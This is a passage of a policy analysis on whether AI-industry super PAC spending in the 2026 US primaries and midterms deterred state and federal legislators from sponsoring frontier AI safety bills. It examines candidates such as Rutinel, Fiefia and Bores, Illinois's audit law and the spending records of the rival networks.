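Rutinel, a state representative, ran in Colorado's 8th district, north of Denver. The Information said he wrote a Colorado AI bill, and he was one of the House sponsors of the state's 2024 AI Act, which aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The act regulates particular uses of AI and doesn't single out the most advanced models, so it isn't a frontier AI bill. The harms it addresses are more familiar to voters, so if writing an AI law wins votes, his should have been easier to campaign on than a frontier bill.

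His district also differed from the two safe seats. CBS News' *Progressive Manny Rutinel projected to win the Democratic primary* (2026) describes it as one of a handful of toss-up seats in the country, and a Republican, Gabe Evans, held it. Democrats choosing a nominee there had to consider who could win in November. In February the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) surveyed ten battleground districts, including his, and found that voters wanted AI guardrails. The institute campaigns for such rules, and the pooled result can't show what people in his district thought.

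AI super PACs spent about $1 million supporting Rutinel, according to The Information. A week before his primary, it also reported that the industry's super PACs and their safety-minded rivals were fighting each other only in the Manhattan race. Rutinel therefore had some of the support Bores had, but not the super PAC fight that made Bores famous.

His opponent was Shannon Bird, a former state representative. Rutinel led by 60.6% to 34.6%, with 82% of votes counted, when the Associated Press declared him the winner (Downs, 2026, *Manny Rutinel wins Democratic primary for Colorado House seat*). Spending $1 million on advertising is unlikely to explain a lead as large as 26 points.

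Local coverage offers better explanations. On the morning of the vote, Downs (2026) reported in *Ethnicity, electability at center of Democratic primary in Colorado* that Latinos are the district's largest group and that the argument was mostly about which candidate was best suited to win there. Hallas (2026), in *Anti-establishment candidates win big in Colorado primary elections*, saw a wider revolt against established politicians that had begun in New York a week earlier. Rutinel ran as the progressive, but Lasher is hard to fit into that revolt because leading local Democrats had backed him.

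In *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary*, Slevin (2026) called the district Colorado's most competitive. Newsweek's list of defeated incumbents includes Evans, whom the magazine rated an AI "booster", so Rutinel won the seat in November. Unlike in Manhattan or San Francisco, voters here could choose between a candidate who wrote an AI law and a strong supporter of the industry. The result is encouraging for bill authors in competitive seats, but Democrats won control of Congress that night, and a Democrat who had never written an AI bill might also have beaten Evans.

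### Doug Fiefia in Utah

Fiefia is a useful contrast because he is a Republican who defied a Republican president. Early in 2026 the White House pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill in the Utah legislature. Axios calls the bill an early target of the administration's campaign against state AI rules. Fiefia won his race for the state Senate in June.

According to Axios, Fiefia criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money during his campaign, and said afterwards that he would keep working on AI in the state Senate. This was riskier for a Republican than for Bores, because Democratic voters were unlikely to punish anyone for opposing Trump's policy. Fiefia's victory suggests that a Republican can clash with the White House over AI and still win, at least in a Utah race for state office, which attracts much less money and attention than a race for Congress.

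Another Utah race that day showed how hard it is to defeat someone over AI. Karianne Lisonbee, a state legislator, challenged Representative Blake Moore in the Republican primary and tried to make his position on a huge proposed data centre a main issue. Moore, who didn't oppose the project, spoke about national security and said that local communities should have a say over water. He won, but he had the advantages of incumbency, so voters may have disliked the project and kept him anyway.

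### Four authors, three wins

| Author | AI bill | Contest and opponent | AI super PAC money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat | RAISE Act | Primary for a safe House seat; Lasher | About $8 million against him; most of the $19 million supporting him | Lost by 4 points |
| Scott Wiener, Democrat | SB 1047 and SB 53 | All-Democratic general election for a safe House seat; Chan | $3.5 million to a group supporting him | Won by about 11 points |
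| Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Colorado AI Act | Primary for a toss-up House seat, then general election; Bird, then Evans | About $1 million supporting him | Led the primary by 26 points when it was called; won in November |
| Doug Fiefia, Republican | Utah transparency bill | State Senate | He campaigned against it; amount unclear | Won |

Bores was the only one of the four bill authors to face a large attack from the industry, and the only one to lose. That doesn't show the attack made the difference, because Leading the Future chose its target and had good reasons to avoid a favourite like Wiener. Bores was also the only one running against a cosponsor of his own bill.

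Three wins out of four are also weak evidence of how writing an AI bill affects a candidate's chances. If each candidate had an even chance and the bills made no difference, at least three of the four would win nearly a third of the time. Their chances weren't even, and the four ran for different offices, before different electorates, after writing different kinds of law. The results can rule out the strongest version of the warning to other politicians, that writing an AI bill ends a career. Rutinel's case is the most useful evidence against that claim because his seat was competitive in November.

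A smaller effect could not be detected from who won and lost, because Rutinel and Wiener would have come out ahead and Bores would have lost with or without it. If authorship cost each of the three Democrats three points of his margin, then without their bills Rutinel would have led Bird by 29 points, Wiener would have beaten Chan by about 14, and Bores would have lost by one. If authorship gained each of them three points, then without their bills Rutinel would have led by 23, Wiener would have won by about eight, and Bores would have lost by seven.

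## Did the spending deter other legislators?

The spending doesn't seem to have stopped state legislators from writing frontier AI bills. In the months after Leading the Future named Bores as its target, legislators in at least six states took them up, and Illinois passed one stricter than SB 53 with only five votes against it. None of these legislators appears to have said publicly that the super PAC made them drop or weaken a bill. Unspoken fear among politicians in Washington is harder to rule out, though by November the super PAC's network had given them less reason to be afraid.

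### What a legislator has to weigh

A legislator considering a frontier AI bill has to weigh its value against the risk of a super PAC attack. The bill is worth writing if *V* > *p* × (*C* − *H*), where *V* is the bill's value to the legislator, *p* is the chance of an attack, *C* is the damage an attack would do, and *H* is the help the other side would then provide.

Suppose a state senator who plans to run for Congress is deciding whether to write a frontier AI bill. The senator, Dana Moss, and the numbers here are invented. She would accept a fall of one percentage point in her chance of winning to write the bill. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a super PAC will target her, and that an attack is equally likely to cut her chance of winning by 20 points or do nothing, so the average damage is 10 points. Friendly groups would win back three of those points. Her expected loss is 10%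 of the remaining seven points, or 0.7 points, which is less than she would accept, so she writes the bill.

Moss then sees a colleague with a similar bill come under attack and lose. Before the attack, he had only a 30% chance of winning. If attacks work, his chance of losing rose from 70% to 90%. If they don't, it stayed at 70%. He was likely to lose in both cases, so his defeat should raise her estimate of the chance that attacks work only from 50% to about 56% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)). But if she forgets that he was an underdog, she may conclude that the attack beat him and that attacks always work.

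| What Moss has seen and concluded | Average damage from an attack | After three points of help | Expected loss at a 10% risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack yet; even odds that attacks work | 10 points | 7 points | 0.7 points | Writes the bill |
| Colleague lost; she remembers he was an underdog | 11.3 points | 8.3 points | 0.8 points | Writes the bill |
| Colleague lost; she blames the attack | 20 points | 17 points | 1.7 points | Drops the bill |
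| Colleague won | 5 points | 2 points | 0.2 points | Writes the bill |

The attacker can therefore gain from a defeat it did not cause. If it targets an underdog with a 30% chance of winning, it has a 70% chance of a defeat to point to, even if its advertisements change no votes. It could gain even if the attack helped its target. Neyman thought the attacks had raised Bores's chances, but still gave him a 70% chance of losing.

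However, attacks must also be frequent to deter legislators. If Moss thinks she has only a 5% chance of being attacked, her expected loss is under 0.9 points even if she is certain that attacks work, so she writes the bill.

Neyman wrote in April that Leading the Future's real aim was to make an example of Bores and frighten other officials away from AI safety. His friends in AI policy in Washington told him it was working. He didn't think politicians should judge the network's strength by the result, but he expected them to draw very different lessons from a one-point win and a one-point loss. His friends' view is worth taking seriously because they talk to congressional offices, but Neyman reported it second-hand, before the vote, and without naming any politician.

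One reader answered that well-known commentators should publicise the evidence that the attack helped Bores, which would move someone like Moss from the third row of the table to the second. The reader added that attack ads are unpleasant for a candidate regardless of how they affect the vote. A politician might avoid the subject for that reason alone.

Adam Kovacevich, the trade-group leader who saw the attack as a warning to other politicians, told Rogelberg that Public First was also sending a signal that it would support anyone who led a push for AI regulation.

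### Frontier bills after November 2025

When Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores, its leaders warned that they would "aggressively oppose" others who followed his path. That week, state legislators said that growing industry opposition had made them more determined to act, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in ’26*. Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the New York Senate's technology committee, said, "We really have a mandate now." But she was talking mostly about discrimination and chatbots, which Leading the Future had not singled out. She also spoke before the legislative session began, when it is easier to be defiant.

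Legislators' behaviour in the session is better evidence. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* lists bills on catastrophic risks from the largest models in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Massachusetts' bill copied the text California had adopted. Most of the others added to that text, and Michigan's was closer to the original RAISE Act, the version that made Bores a target. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reported that sponsors in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah combined catastrophic risk with protection for children. They may have done this to make the bills harder to attack, but it added duties for developers.

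These numbers don't prove that the threat had no effect. California and New York had just given other states a model to copy, so the number of bills would probably have risen anyway, and it might have risen further without the threat. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* counts only a handful of frontier bills in each session, among thousands related to AI. If what happened to Bores had persuaded three or four legislators not to draft one, nobody outside their offices would know.

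Two politicians did soften AI bills around that time. Governor Hochul cut back the RAISE Act in December, a month after the threat. But she also had California's law to copy and Trump's new order to consider, and the super PAC was targeting a House candidate, not her. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, narrowed his broad AI bill to cover mainly hiring decisions. It was not a frontier bill, and he had already failed twice to pass a wider one. "It's a pragmatic approach," he told Pluribus News, which also cited a finding that only 9.5% of state bills affecting companies' use or development of AI had passed in 2025. That low pass rate gives legislators good reason to narrow their bills even without a threat.

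Bill authors could also get help other than super PAC advertising. Encode AI gave Doug Fiefia's campaign in Utah $10,000 in January 2026, days before he introduced his frontier transparency bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). Encode and the Secure AI Project also spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska by mid-March, and Encode paid for a poll and mass text messages in support of the Utah bill. The newspaper presented this as liberal influence over Republican states, while Encode says it works with both parties. Such support can matter more to a state legislator than a promise of future advertising, because it makes the bill more likely to pass.

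Fiefia's bill failed because of a different threat, opposition from the White House. A Utah House committee had approved the bill unanimously, but on 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* reported that the bill "quickly died". The letter, from a president of their own party, seems to have persuaded Utah's Republican senators at almost no cost.

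Fiefia was not deterred. He challenged Dan McCay, a state senator who welcomed the bill's failure, and beat him in the Republican primary. His win doesn't show that voters wanted the bill. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that two other prominent Utah Republicans, including the president of the state Senate, lost the same night. McCay blamed general anger about the cost of petrol, food and housing.

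### Illinois passes a stricter law

Illinois provides the clearest evidence that the spending did not deter legislators. Leading the Future had named it as one of the first four states where it would work. The Information reported that Meta was spending tens of millions of dollars on legislative races in Illinois and Texas. The Illinois legislature passed a frontier AI bill in May 2026, while Leading the Future was still attacking Bores. The House vote was unanimous, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted no. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, two weeks after Bores lost.

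The law largely follows California's and New York's, but it also requires the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year. Wiener had dropped audits from SB 53 in the bill's last weeks. TechNet, a trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Legislators kept the audit requirement, which starts in 2028.

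But the two sponsors, Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech, took less of a risk than Bores had, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported their bill. An OpenAI representative told a Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction, which MultiState describes as a sudden change of heart. Leading the Future is separate from OpenAI, but its largest individual donor's company had endorsed the bill, so attacking legislators for it would have looked odd.

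Illinois therefore shows that legislators will write a frontier bill when the leading developers accept it. It doesn't show whether they would fight for a ban on releasing dangerous models, the part of the RAISE Act that the industry most disliked. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Scott Wisor, a policy director at the Secure AI Project, pointed out that auditors will check whether a company has followed its own safety plan, so a company with a poor plan could pass the audit and still release something risky. If the attack on Bores discouraged anyone, it may have discouraged legislators from trying to close that gap.

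There is even less evidence about members of Congress, the group Neyman's friends were talking about. Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC in July that he had seen more AI bills introduced and more discussion of them, especially as worries grew about powerful new models. He has an interest in saying so, and introducing a bill commits a member to very little. Still, the increase he describes is the opposite of what we would expect if the spending had intimidated members.

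### Candidates who took the money and candidates who attacked it

Candidates usually did not need a public position on AI to accept help from an AI super PAC. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission's advertisement for Chris Gober in Texas mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". On the safety side, Public First supported two other Texas candidates with little public record on AI, Democrat Colin Allred and Republican Alexandra Mealer. A Public First representative told Transformer that both had expressed "strong views" in private. In Utah, Public First's Republican arm spent nearly $880,000 on Representative Celeste Maloy, according to the Deseret News (2026). KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* noted that she had once been chief legal counsel to Chris Stewart, who runs that arm.

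Public First's spending on such candidates made its promise to legislators less clear. If it supports people who say the right things privately or have worked for one of its leaders, candidates can get its help without writing a bill. The bill authors it did support, Bores and Wiener, received far more than most, so a promise to authors still existed. But a legislator deciding whether to write a bill might notice safer ways to earn its support.

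Other candidates, like Lasher and Fiefia, found the money more useful as a target. Annie Andrews, the Democratic Senate candidate in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, took a middle course by trying to steer small amounts of technology money to fellow Democrats. He thought voters wouldn't mind donations that weren't "billionaire-size", in The Information's words. Their choices suggest that these politicians neither expected AI money to end their careers nor counted on it to win them votes.

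Leading the Future could frighten other politicians only if they believed it had beaten Bores. But its election-night statement about "strong and smart guardrails" didn't name him, according to a news article that Encode AI reposted. The group also wouldn't tell the reporter whether it planned to intervene in other competitive races. It may have thought everyone would draw the lesson anyway.

The phrase was much softer than the language the network's leaders had used about Bores in November, though it doesn't prove that the network had changed its policy. The leaders may have decided that open opposition to regulation had become a liability.

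### The spring primaries

A politician judging the threat would also look at the networks' record in other races. The first test came in March, when two Trump-endorsed Texas Republicans, Gober and Jessica Steinmann, each won more than half the vote and avoided run-offs. American Mission had spent heavily on both. Transformer inferred from the margins that their races had never been close. It thought the easy wins helped Leading the Future claim an early victory, impress people who didn't follow Texas politics and warn candidates who had not yet taken a position on AI.

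Public First put its early money into closer contests. Allred, Mealer and a third Texas candidate, Carlos De La Cruz, all went to run-offs, and Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly won. Spending on close races gave the group a better chance to affect who entered Congress, but made it look less powerful, at least at first. By early July, every candidate it had supported except Bores had won their primary, according to CNBC.

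Illinois also voted in March, and the technology industry's spending there became an issue itself. Most advertisements from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs again did not mention their industries, but Fortune (2026) reported that the spending drew heavy criticism. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group, spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Senate primary, but she won. Leading the Future supported Jesse Jackson Jr. for a House seat, and he was its only candidate to lose a primary by July.

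| Contest | Spending | How close it was | Result for the spender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas House primary, March | Leading the Future network, $747,550 for Gober | Not close | Won |
| Texas House primary, March | Leading the Future network, $511,025 for Steinmann | Not close | Won |
| North Carolina House primary, March | Leading the Future network, $509,067 for Laurie Buckhout | Five points | Won |
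| North Carolina House primary, March | Public First network, $1.62 million for Foushee | Very close | Won |
| Manhattan House primary, June | Leading the Future network, about $8 million against Bores | Four points | Won |
| Manhattan House primary, June | Public First network, about $13 million for Bores | Four points | Lost |
| South Carolina Senate election, November | Leading the Future network, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Competitive | Lost |
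| California 34th district, November | Pro-safety super PACs, $1.01 million against Jimmy Gomez and for Angela Gonzales-Torres | Unclear | Won |

The Manhattan race was unusual for its cost as well as its result. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on Bores. Leading the Future had not attacked anyone else on that scale. As of early July, CNBC listed 28 candidates the group supported and only one, Bores, whom it opposed. Even a legislator who believed the attack had beaten Bores could reasonably think they were unlikely to be the next target.

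The day before the Manhattan vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the cryptocurrency industry's strategy did not work for AI. Bores's defeat made that conclusion look premature, but the two industries did face different public attitudes. Few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency, so Fairshake could punish the industry's critics without starting an argument it was likely to lose. Many more voters disliked AI companies, and each attack by the companies' investors gave the target a chance to voice that dislike.

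### The retreat from contested races

By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis. In July, when the network had $31 million, Axios had expected that the biggest spending might lie ahead. Sledge found that just 5% of direct spending by all AI super PACs had gone to the contested general-election races that would decide control of Congress.

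Totals from Tech Influence Watch, the tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, also show the slowdown. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that AI groups had spent $55.5 million on federal races by mid-August. Their final total was about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, so they spent less than half as much in the last two and a half months as they had by then.

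Leading the Future did spend heavily on one competitive race. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support Graham, the Republican candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Andrews. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the network's total general-election spending at about $10 million, most of it on safe seats. Almost half of the total went to supporting Graham, so very little was left for other close races. The $4.8 million is also more than 5% of all the AI groups' spending, so some of it probably came after The Intercept's count or fell outside its definition of a contested race.

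Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That explanation fits the timing, but the network also had reason to be careful because it wants allies in both parties. Helping a Republican in a close race could anger the Democrats who might soon control the House, while in a safe seat it can support the likely winner without making a powerful enemy. Under either explanation, the network would also be reluctant to launch another campaign like the one against Bores. Kovacevich had already told Rogelberg in June that it was "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon".

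The network can also still afford another attack like the one in Manhattan. It ended the election with just over $20 million, more than twice what it spent on Bores, and its donors could give more at any time. Its restraint in 2026 lowers the risk to future bill authors but doesn't remove it.

### How the winners and losers kept score

A high win rate can make a super PAC look more powerful than it is. A group that supports enough favourites can lose most of its difficult races and still have an excellent record. White's *Election results* counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one party. In safer races, the tracker separates money spent on the favourite from money spent on the underdog.

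A Fairshake spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the super PAC had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The cryptocurrency industry also spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won. His defeat in 2024 had been the most persuasive example of the strategy that Leading the Future copied.

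White says these groups get much of their influence in Congress from lawmakers' fear, and that the November results reduced that fear. She found that most of the cryptocurrency and AI money in competitive races had supported losing candidates. Cryptocurrency money made up about $170 million of the $250 million total, so her finding is weaker evidence about AI groups alone. But Leading the Future's wins also came mostly in easy races, and its largest spending in a competitive race in November failed.

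The safety side also had reasons to exaggerate. Carson called Bores's loss a "tactical defeat" and hoped it would bring Public First more support, and the group did raise more money afterwards. In November, Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, most of the Republicans supported by either network in the closest races lost. Those defeats seem to reflect a bad election for Republicans more than a judgement on AI policy.

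The safety groups have a better claim to influence in one Los Angeles House race. According to Transformer's tracker, they spent $712,000 against Representative Jimmy Gomez and $300,000 for his challenger, Angela Gonzales-Torres, who won. Defeating a sitting member of Congress could make others more cautious about offending supporters of AI safety, just as Leading the Future wanted them to be about offending the industry. But $1 million is a modest sum for a House race, and Gomez might have lost without it. Public First can still benefit from his defeat even if its spending didn't cause it.

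Stan reports that in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman was not speaking for Leading the Future, but OpenAI's president had been one of the group's largest donors. The spending can deter other legislators only if they believe the donors will spend again, and Altman's remark gave them a reason to doubt that.
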